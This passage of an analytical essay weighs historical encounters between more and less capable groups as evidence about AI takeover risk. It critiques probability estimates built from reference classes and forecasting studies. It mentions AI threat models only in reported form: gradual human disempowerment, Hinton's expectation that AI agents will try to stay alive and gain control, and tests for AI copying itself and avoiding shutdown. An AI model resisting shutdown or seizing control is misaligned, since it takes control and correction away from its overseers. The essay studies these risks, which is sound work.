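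Advanced AI could remove this dependence without any machine planning a takeover. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and governments would then raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Companies could spend part of their growing wealth persuading politicians and the public not to interfere. Each decision might look sensible to the person making it. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment.

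In the milder version, people remain rich but have little say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America today, which they describe as more vibrant than ever in some ways but marginal within modern states. In the severe version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, so people can no longer afford necessities, and human extinction could plausibly follow.

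Oil states are the closest available test, because a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. Many such governments are autocratic, and several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little political power, which looks like the milder version of disempowerment. But Norway and Alaska stayed democratic and used their oil money to build large public funds. Both had elected governments before the oil revenue arrived, and Alaska's voters approved their fund by two to one. Good institutions may therefore survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, if those institutions are in place beforehand. The test is incomplete because every oil state still needs people to serve in its army and police.

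Being needed is not enough to protect a group. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. American farmers in 1900 could not have managed without horses, but the horses had no influence. People gain influence when they can withhold their work together and bargain over the terms, which enslaved people could rarely do and horses never could. Support also sometimes continues after people stop being useful. Many states pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and have working relatives, and partly because most people think it is right.

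Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on competition rewarding those who hand decisions to AI. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that requiring human approval of every decision would make a company too slow to compete, but they think looser forms of control will prevail because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and took the lead while its less careful competitors, Cruise and Uber, fell behind. They also admit that competition between social media companies did not work this way, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. A gradual loss of human influence looks more like the social media case, because nobody could tell which company's decision had caused it, whereas a car crash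 happens at a known time and place and involves a known manufacturer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. If mass unemployment led to unrest or destroyed demand for AI companies' products, it might slow that progress and give people time to respond. But a shock big enough to halt investment would also do serious harm, and progress might resume afterwards.

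### When the less capable party is in charge

In a few arrangements, a less capable party seems to direct a more capable one. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of this. Fortune (2025) reports that he expects intelligent AI agents to try to stay alive and gain more control. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct so that it will protect people anyway. Entrepreneur reports that he did not know how to do this technically.

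Natural selection maintains the original arrangement. A tendency to help relatives spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how many more surviving offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is how many fewer the helper has. For a mother and her child *r* is one half, so care spreads if the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. Hormones and the sound of crying prompt the care, and in humans, family pressure and the law reinforce it. Even so, parents in many societies have abandoned infants they could not feed.

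Care for an unrelated creature is less stable than care for kin. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, but birds that cuckoos often exploit tend to evolve the ability to recognise and throw out strange eggs. An AI would share no genes with people, so developers would need another way to keep its concern for humans from fading as the system changed.

Babies also have less control than Hinton implied. Crying gets a baby fed, but the parents decide where it lives and what it eats. Hinton seems willing to accept something similar for humanity. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". By the definitions used here, people in that position would have lost control, however kindly the AI treated them. Unlike babies, who grow up and take over their own affairs, humans might never catch up with the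 AI.

Shareholders have a better claim to be in charge. They usually know far less about a company than its managers do, but they can vote to replace the directors, tie managers' pay to results, hire auditors who are as expert as the managers, and go to court if a manager steals from the company. These controls sometimes fail, as they did at Enron, an American energy company whose executives hid its debts until it went bankrupt in 2001. But several of those executives went to prison. Shareholders are not really the weaker side, because they have the help of other experts and of institutions, such as the courts and the police, that are more powerful than either shareholders or managers.

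Civilian governments have no such backing against their own armies. Soldiers usually obey because they believe they should, and because a plotter can't be sure that other units will join in. But these restraints often fail. Plotters have attempted more than 450 coups worldwide since 1950, and about half succeeded.

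## What rate the cases yield

When a clearly more capable group arrived, the earlier group usually lost land or control of its affairs, but it seldom died out. Only a few encounters support this, because in most cases it is hard to say which side was more capable.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "unclear" covers both missing evidence and advantages that pointed in different directions.

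| Newcomer and earlier group | Was the newcomer more capable? | Fate of the earlier group | Main mechanism | Time taken | Did capability cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Unclear, except in numbers | Absorption | Unsettled | 2,600 to 5,400 years in Europe | Unproven |
| Modern humans and Denisovans | Unclear | At least partly absorption | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
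| Modern humans and *Homo floresiensis* | Very probably, if they met | Extinction | Drought, perhaps with other causes | Unknown | Not shown |
| Modern humans and *Homo luzonensis* | Unclear | Disappeared | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Early modern humans and Neanderthals in the Levant | Unclear | Remained, while the newcomers disappeared | Climate or competition | Tens of thousands of years | No displacement |
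| Farmers and foragers on fertile soil | Yes | Mostly absorption | Settlement, faster growth, intermarriage | About 2,500 years across Europe | Probably |
| Farmers and foragers in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands | Unclear | Coexistence | Intermarriage | About 3,000 years | No displacement |
| Steppe herders and northern European farmers | Unclear | Mostly absorption | Unknown | A few centuries | Unproven |
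| Southern farmers and farmers near Paris | No known difference | Full or partial replacement | Resettlement of thinly populated land | At most a few centuries | Probably not |
| Thule and Dorset | Yes | Probably extinction | Unknown | At most a few centuries | Plausible, if they met |
| Thule and Norse Greenlanders | Unclear | Loss of all territory | Probably cooling and isolation | Two to three centuries | Doubtful |
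| Spaniards and the Aztec and Inca empires | Unclear: better weapons, far fewer people | Loss of control | War, alliances, epidemics | Just over 2 years to the fall of the Aztec capital, 40 to the fall of the last Inca state | Partly |
| Spain, later Chile, and the Mapuche | Unclear at first, yes by the 1860s | Long independence, then loss of control | War | Over 300 years | Probably |
| Europeans and tropical Africa | Unclear until about 1880, then yes | Loss of control, mostly reversed | Conquest | About 35 years after 1880 | Probably |
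| Italy and Ethiopia in 1896 | Unclear | Kept its independence | War | About a year | No displacement |
| Western powers and Japan | Yes | Partial loss of control, reversed | Threat of force | A few years | Yes |
| British settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians | Yes | Between absorption and loss of control | Killing, dispossession, disease | About 30 years | Very probably |
| Māori and Moriori | Yes | Loss of control | Killing and enslavement | Months | Very probably |
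| Humans and large mammals | Yes | Extinction of about half the species | Hunting, with some effect of climate | Tens of thousands of years | Probably, for most |
| Humans and great apes | Yes | Loss of territory and control | Hunting, forest clearance, disease | Mostly the past century | Yes |
| Engines and working horses | Yes, at farm work | Numbers on US farms fell by 87% | Cheaper replacement | 38 years | Yes |
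| States or companies and individuals | Yes | Partial loss of control, often with better lives | Dependence in both directions | Centuries | Partly |

In seven encounters between groups of modern humans, the newcomer was clearly more capable: the farmers on fertile soil, the Thule in Dorset territory, Chile in Mapuche territory, the colonial powers in Africa after about 1880, the American warships in Japan, the British in Tasmania and the Māori on the Chatham Islands. The earlier group lost land or control in all seven. Japan and most of Africa recovered, but the loss lasted in the other five. The Dorset are the only earlier group that probably died out, and they may have done so before the Thule arrived.

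Hindsight may have influenced the coding, because anyone who judges these encounters already knows how they ended. The farmers who failed to take over the wetlands and the Italians who lost to Ethiopia both count as "unclear". Both judgements have good reasons behind them, but they also remove two failures from the count.

### From a count to a probability

If seven out of seven encounters ended in a loss, the raw rate is 100 per cent, but an eighth is not certain to end the same way. The rule of succession avoids implying certainty by estimating the chance of an outcome in the next case as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of times it occurred in *n* past cases.

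The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any cases are counted. If the outcome occurs in *k* of *n* cases, the plausibility of a rate *θ* becomes proportional to *θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The mean of this distribution is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and its middle 95 per cent gives an interval for the true rate.

For the seven clear encounters, the rule gives a probability of 0.89 for any loss of land or control, 0.67 for a lasting loss and 0.22 for extinction. The interval for extinction runs from 0.03 to 0.53. If the wetland farmers and the Italians also count as more capable newcomers, the figure for any loss drops to 8/11, or 0.73.

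The extinct human species produce an even wider spread. The popular version of the argument treats four populations as if modern humans had met and displaced them all: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *H. floresiensis* and *H. luzonensis*. Other ways of counting are at least as defensible:

| What to count | Outcomes | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four populations, all gone | 4 of 4 | 5/6, or 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
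| Only the two that DNA shows modern humans met | 2 of 2 | 3/4, or 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| A single event, because one species displaced all four | 1 of 1 | 2/3, or 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| Only one of the four displaced through greater capability | 1 of 4 | 2/6, or 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.72 |
| Each arrival in Neanderthal territory: five that failed and one that lasted | 1 of 6 | 2/8, or 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
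| One in 18 species of *Homo* | 1 of 18 | 2/20, or 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.26 |

These counts are illustrative, not measured rates. Counting even one population as displaced through greater capability is generous, since nobody has shown that this is what happened to Neanderthals. The estimates range from 0.10 to 0.83, even though every row is based on much the same fossils and DNA.

The rule also ignores everything except the count. Its best-known example comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who assumed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days and put the odds that it would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many critics called this absurd and ignored his remark that the odds would be far higher for anyone who understood why the sun rises. Similarly, a count of four cases would be of little use to someone who knew why Neanderthals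 disappeared.

### Cases with a shared cause

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the rate is constant. Researchers who compare societies call the lack of independence Galton's problem. *Parasites and politics* explains that traits several cultures inherited from one source are copies, not separate outcomes of the same cause. Geography can also produce misleading correlations. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example of countries' Nobel prizes and IKEA stores, which correlate because both are concentrated in northern Europe. According to *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, standard practice is still to treat each nation as a separate data point despite this problem.

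All four extinct human populations faced *Homo sapiens*. If *Homo sapiens* had one unusual advantage, or if one period of unstable climate weakened several populations at once, the four extinctions are not fully independent. In survey statistics, *n* cases with an average correlation of *ρ* count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, but if it were 0.5, the four cases would count as 1.6, and the rule of succession would put the chance of extinction in the next case at 0.72 instead of 0.83.

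Lack of independence is a much larger problem for the megafauna, because the species on one continent met the same hunters and the same climate. Counting the 178 lost species and 183 survivors as independent cases gives a loss rate of about 49 per cent, give or take 5 points. If we treat the five continents as the cases instead, the average share of genera lost is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 23 to 97 per cent. Even that interval is too narrow, because the same species, humans, arrived on all five continents.

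Conquests also share causes. Pizarro had learned from Cortés, and Old World epidemics hit both the Aztec and Inca empires. Recoveries share causes too, since two world wars weakened several colonial powers at once. The dozens of African states that gained independence within a generation therefore can't be counted as unrelated cases.

More cases with the same newcomer would not solve this. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem that the philosopher Karl Popper raised. If two hypotheses both predict the evidence with certainty, the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. One version of Popper's example compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are white". Someone who looks for swans only in Raleigh can never tell which is right.

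The hypotheses "more capable groups displace others" and "*Homo sapiens* displaces others" both predict the loss of the Neanderthals, the mammoths and the gorillas' forests. A thousand more extinctions caused by humans would therefore not favor either hypothesis over the other. Only the first applies to AI, and evidence that supports it over the second has to come from encounters in which the newcomers were not *H. sapiens*, or in which human groups differed in capability.

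### How much the prior decides

The rule's estimate is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior's starting value of one half. With *n* cases, the starting value has a weight of 2 / (*n* + 2), which is two thirds for one case, one third for four, and a tenth for 18.

A different prior can therefore change the estimate a lot. The Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to represent ignorance, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Its estimate is (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1), or 0.90 for four losses in four cases. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors meant to represent ignorance should give different estimates from the same data.

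The biologist J. B. S. Haldane started with a 50 per cent chance that the rule under study has no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that this multiplies Laplace's estimate after *n* cases without an exception by (*n* + 3) / (*n* + 2). The probability that the next case follows the rule is then 0.97 after four out of four cases, and 0.89 after a single case.

A sceptic might instead start from an expected rate of 10 per cent and give it about as much weight as ten earlier cases. The same four losses would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 5/14, or 0.36. After 400 losses in 400 independent cases, all four estimates would be at or above 0.98, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

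Martin and colleagues propose a method that needs no prior. For ten successes in ten trials, its 95 per cent range for the success rate runs from 0.73 to 1. So even ten independent displacements in a row would be compatible with a quarter of more capable newcomers failing.

### The fullest published estimate

Freitas-Groff made the fullest published attempt to turn the historical record into probabilities for AI. His 2023 report won one of two second prizes in a contest with 135 entries, run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Freitas-Groff called the report rough and meant it as a starting point for forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such estimates altogether, arguing that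 extinction from AI has no reference class.

He collected dozens of estimates and grouped them into classes. Five of these classes yield a chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years:

| Class | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species that are more intelligent or newly capable | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
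| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defects in products such as cars and drugs | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.06% |

He estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He also estimated that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to humans, with averages of 16 to 26 per cent.

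The species class matters most, because he gave it the greatest weight and it has the highest average. Its figures also differ between the report's summary and main text. The 50-year mean is 6.69 per cent in the summary and 8.24 per cent in the main text, and the mean with no time limit is 8.91 per cent and 11.0 per cent respectively.

### Dividing by eight

His species estimates begin with the share of mammals that humans have eliminated or may soon eliminate. He then divided each share by the number of great apes or primates, because as far as he knew no species except humans had caused widespread extinctions:

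| Starting figure | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% (÷ 8 species) | 0.11% (÷ 450 species) |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species lost | 34.1% | 4.26% (÷ 8 species) | 0.08% (÷ 450 species) |
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 16.8% (÷ 4 genera) | 0.93% (÷ 72 genera) |
| All mammal species, projected losses over 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% (÷ 8 species) or 3.99% (÷ 4 genera) | 0.04% (÷ 450 species) or 0.22% (÷ 72 genera) |

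Three more figures, for mammals that people introduced to new places, are all below 0.6 per cent.

If one great ape species eliminates half the megafauna and the other seven eliminate none, dividing by eight correctly gives an average of 6.25 per cent per species. But a forecast for AI depends on how AI compares with humans, not with the average ape. Dividing by eight amounts to assuming a one in eight chance that AI affects us as humans affected large mammals, and no chance of extinction otherwise. Someone who raised the one in eight to one half would get 25 per cent.

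One in eight could be too high or too low for AI. Freitas-Groff counted only living species, to avoid including some that lasted a very short time, but this also leaves out Neanderthals, who lasted several hundred thousand years. Adding the Neanderthals and the five other human populations that survived into the last 300,000 years or so would make 14 species and lower the figure to 3.6 per cent, assuming that none of them caused any of the losses. On the other hand, one in eight may be too low because advanced AI, unlike orangutans, would by definition match humans at most of the work that gives humans control.

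The seven other apes' failure to cause extinctions is also largely a single observation, because they are close relatives and none of them has writing, farming or firearms.

The starting figures also have problems. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* says that about 34 per cent of all mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but Freitas-Groff applies nearly the same figure only to large and medium-sized mammals. Barnosky's count fits the narrower description much better, since his 178 lost species are less than 4 per cent of all mammals. Steinhardt also notes that about 4 per cent of mammal species would normally die out over 40,000 years, at roughly one extinction per species per million years. Freitas-Groff's 50 per cent is not adjusted for species that would have died out anyway.

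### Weights and averages

His weights within the species class make little difference. A plain average of its 17 estimates is 11.9 per cent, and his weighted mean in the main text is 11.0 per cent. Whether to divide the estimates matters far more. The four undivided figures average 42 per cent, the five figures per great ape average 6.7 per cent, and the five per primate average less than 0.3 per cent. Including all three kinds gives a figure in between, but does not settle what that figure measures.

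The weights between classes matter somewhat more. His overall arithmetic mean for 50 years is 3.75 per cent, and giving the five classes equal weight lowers it to 2.6 per cent. Using a geometric mean lowers the result much more, to 0.03 per cent.

An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so a high estimate can dominate. A geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so an estimate near zero pulls the result down sharply. If one reference class gives 50 per cent and another gives 0.05 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 25 per cent, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 2 per cent.

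The arithmetic mean seems better here than the geometric mean. If there is an even chance that the reference class giving 50 per cent is the right guide, the total probability is at least 25 per cent, however small the other estimate is. A single zero would also make the whole geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest value, which is probably why the geometric mean for current AI systems is higher than the arithmetic one.

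His estimates for inventions also vary with the prior. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so he used the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1 / (2 + 2*n*) after *n* inventions without an extinction. For nine categories of threatening invention, this gives 5 per cent, whereas the uniform prior would give 1/11, or 9 per cent. He also calculated that a true rate as high as 40 per cent would still leave a 1 per cent chance of seeing no extinction in nine cases, so the record of inventions excludes hardly any rate that people seriously propose. He recognised that these estimates depend heavily on the prior, and thought they should perhaps serve as an upper limit.

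The estimate for known threats may be too low. Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, or about 2 per century. All were epidemics, wars or famines. Events that killed 10 per cent were about ten times rarer. If the pattern continued up to 100 per cent, the chance of extinction in 50 years would be about 1 per cent, nearly 200 times Freitas-Groff's average for known threats. An extrapolation that far beyond the data is unreliable, but it shows how uncertain the estimate for this class is too.

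### From years to computations

The megafauna disappeared over tens of thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff combined two assumptions to estimate what a fast-moving AI might do in 10 or 50 years. The first is that AI works at the speed of a biological species, which reduces the human-based estimates to zero for both periods. The second is that the harm depends on how many computations AI has performed. Using a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated a 24.7 per cent chance that AI would match, within ten years, the number of computations humans had performed up to the megafauna extinctions, and he used 100 per cent for the 50-year period.

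For megafauna species, the computing assumption therefore gives 0.247 × 50, or 12.4 per cent, after ten years and the full 50 per cent after 50 years. The result depends on how the assumptions are weighted. For control of resources, he describes weighting them equally and says he took the same approach to extinction. But his 50-year extinction means are three quarters of the means with no time limit, which suggests he gave the computing assumption a weight of about three quarters. Equal weights would lower the 50-year species mean from 6.69 to about 4.5 per cent, or from 8.24 to 5.5 per cent with the figures in the main text.

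Computation is also probably a poor measure of harm. Thinking faster would not have changed how slowly large mammals breed, and the great apes' recent losses came from human technology and population size, not from better brains. An AI might act much faster than humans did, but we can't infer how fast from the number of its computations.

### What control of resources measures

The range of 5 to 60 per cent is a share of resources, not the chance of an AI takeover. Freitas-Groff based it on quantities such as the proportion of land that humans use, government spending as a share of the US economy and the proportion of work that machines could do. He also included the chance that a major invention transforms society, which is a probability and not a share. He notes that control of resources in this sense could increase human potential. Land that an AI farms on human instructions would count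 towards the total, although the humans would still be in charge.

One of his averages must be wrong. He estimates AI's share of the economy after 50 years at 34.3 to 69.3 per cent, with a weighted mean of 30.5 per cent, but an average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it. Correcting this would raise the overall estimate of AI control.

### The missing class of human species

Freitas-Groff left extinct human species out of his calculation. A reader suggested that they were a closer comparison than mammoths or lions, because their needs were more like those of *H. sapiens* and they were more likely to compete with it for resources. Freitas-Groff broadly agreed, but found the rate for these species too unclear to use. He thought it was probably similar to his estimate for species in general, so he gave that class more weight.

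Freitas-Groff thought that only Neanderthals and *H. floresiensis* might have died out because of *H. sapiens*, and that the evidence for *H. floresiensis* was rough. He did not count absorption as extinction. That left perhaps one species out of about 18 in the genus *Homo*, or 5.6 per cent. The reader asked whether he believed that climate had caused most of the losses, since it had become a less popular explanation for the megafauna extinctions. Freitas-Groff replied that climate seemed to have the most support in the literature, and that most of the human species had disappeared much earlier than the megafauna.

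His reply about dates undermines the figure of one in 18. Most of those species died out before *H. sapiens* existed, so they could not have encountered it and do not belong in the count. Apart from *H. sapiens*, only about six known human populations were alive in the last 300,000 years or so. With one loss among those six, the rule of succession gives 2/8, or 0.25, and it is not certain that modern humans met even half of them.

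## Which past cases belong in the comparison

Anyone who estimates a rate from past cases must first decide which cases to count. In Freitas-Groff's estimates, the average chance of extinction was over 1,000 times higher for new species than for known threats such as asteroids, and better calculations can't determine which of the two is more like AI.

### One event, many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn explained the difficulty with an invented example in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two rates support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

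Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule works if someone has collected statistics on English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, but otherwise it gives no answer, because neither of Venn's groups contains the other.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main definitions of probability face the same problem as the frequency definition, or avoid it only by being no guide to what to believe. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The Englishman has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his real chance. That may clarify what a probability is, but it doesn't tell the man which one to use when deciding whether to book a ticket.

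*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its classes work well overall, but people who forecast the effects of advanced AI have only one case.

AI fits at least three descriptions, each with a different record:

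| AI as | Past cases | What usually happened | Similar cases that went differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new species | Humans among other large mammals | About half the species died out, and many survivors lost territory | Chimpanzees, which have never controlled mice |
| A new technology | Steam engines, electricity, nuclear weapons | Humanity survived and people stayed in charge | Muskets, which helped a Māori group conquer the Moriori |
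| A new institution | States and companies | People gave up some control and often lived better | Egypt's Mamluks, slave soldiers who overthrew the ruling dynasty in 1250 |

All three descriptions are partly true, and there is no rule for deciding which matters most. Even someone who settles on "new species" can reach an alarming answer by thinking of mammoths, which died out as humans spread, or a comforting one by thinking of mice, which have thrived alongside us.

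*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the choice of comparison cases always depends on the analyst's intuition, but that how much this matters varies. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20 per cent depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for an insurer. The essay treats AI as the opposite extreme, because past extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

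The essay also quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who is more hopeful about finding comparisons for unusual events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock thought a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The essay is too strict about loss of control, because encounters between human groups provide some evidence about what happens when one side is much more capable.

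### Three distortions in the record

Choosing a class would be hard enough with a complete record, and the actual one is distorted in at least three ways.

People tend to rate a group as more capable because it won. Around 1200, Song China had gunpowder weapons, printed books, paper money and tens of millions of people. The Mongols were herders with a far smaller population. By 1279 they had conquered all of China, and it now seems obvious that they were the stronger side. In a test of whether stronger groups usually win, their earlier victories over other states are fair evidence of their strength, but the conquest of the Song can't be used because it is the outcome being tested.

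Suppose the newcomers were more capable in 50 of 100 encounters and displaced the earlier group in 25 of those, a rate of 50 per cent. They also displaced the earlier group in 15 of the other 50. A historian who wrongly rates the newcomers in those 15 encounters as more capable, and wrongly excludes 10 encounters in which more capable newcomers failed, will find 40 displacements in 55 encounters, or 73 per cent.

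Judging capability by the outcome therefore inflates the estimate, though too much caution can make it too low. If modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals through wider alliances, which leave little archaeological evidence, then coding the case as "unclear" omits a displacement that should count.

People also remember conquests better than stalemates. Julius Caesar's conquest of Gaul is famous, but few readers could name any of Rome's campaigns in what is now Scotland. Roman armies invaded the area at least three times between the first and third centuries and never held it for long, even though Rome had more soldiers, better engineers and a much larger economy than the people it was fighting there. Forgetting such cases makes displacement look more common than it was.

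For extinction, the direction of the bias is less clear, because people also forget small groups that vanished before anyone wrote about them. The Dorset left no known descendants, and archaeologists recognised them as a separate culture only in 1925. Other groups may have disappeared leaving even less evidence, which would make the observed extinction rate too low.

The third distortion is survivorship bias, because everyone who studies past displacements descends from people who survived them. If Neanderthals had absorbed the modern humans who reached Europe, their descendants might now conclude that established populations usually outlast newcomers. We can't easily tell whether this bias raises or lowers the estimated rate of displacement, because our ancestors were the newcomers in some encounters and the residents in others.

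Our history can't include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. A record with no extinctions can therefore make such risks look lower than they were. Suppose humanity has faced five threats, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would survive all five 59 per cent of the time, and its historians would then count no extinctions in five cases. If each threat had a 50 per cent chance, humanity would survive only 3 per cent of the time, but any surviving historians would count the same. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this, because some think our existence is evidence that the risks were low. The problem doesn't arise for the mammoths or the Dorset, because plenty of people remained to study their disappearance.

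### Twenty-two forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

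The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast among the concerned fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

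The sceptics and the concerned participants started from different past cases. The sceptics thought rapid human extinction was unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them.

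The starting point also affected how participants calculated the risk. One concerned participant observed that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humans to die out and multiply their probabilities, whereas the concerned did the same with the things that must go right for humans to survive. With four steps at 50 per cent each, the first method gives about a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The second gives about a 6 per cent chance of survival, and so about a 94 per cent chance of extinction.

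Some sceptics drew a different lesson from other species. One asked who in their right mind would try to wipe out every last cockroach. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects an AI to hate people, but it doesn't address the concern that an indifferent AI could wipe people out without meaning to. Humans may have helped drive mammoths extinct, for example, though as far as anyone knows nobody set out to do so.

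The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The concerned participants gave a median 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for those who remained. Both groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen. The other eight expected it eventually, though some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad.

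The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and 22 participants are too few to represent anyone else, so 20 and 0.12 per cent should not be treated as the two main schools of expert opinion. The project is better evidence about why such disagreements last. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together by 2030. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

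Participants also expected to learn more from people who already reasoned as they did. If well-known AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would have changed its own estimates substantially, but the median sceptic would not have changed theirs.

The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its lack of a winner is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations and found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. It included only scholars who had completed a collaboration, so it leaves out the ones that broke down, much as histories of conquest leave out stalemates.

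### How such forecasters have fared

Most of the collaboration's questions concern events up to 2030. Earlier results come from a larger tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

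Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. These errors count against expecting AI to progress slowly just because most things do. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since a system can excel at mathematics without being able or inclined to harm anyone.

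Superforecasters and experts also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they did not underestimate every new technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

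Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the results also did not show whose view of the long-term risks to trust.

Forecasters may be unable to establish a useful track record on very small risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before we could be 95 per cent confident that the better forecaster would score higher.

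Even survival to 2100 may not settle the argument. Scott Alexander (2023) pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* that survival would tell us little about whether the risk had been 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent. It would tell us somewhat more about which of the 22 forecasters' two medians, 20 and 0.12 per cent, was right, but someone who had thought them equally credible would still give the higher one a 44 per cent chance.

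### The case for the outside view

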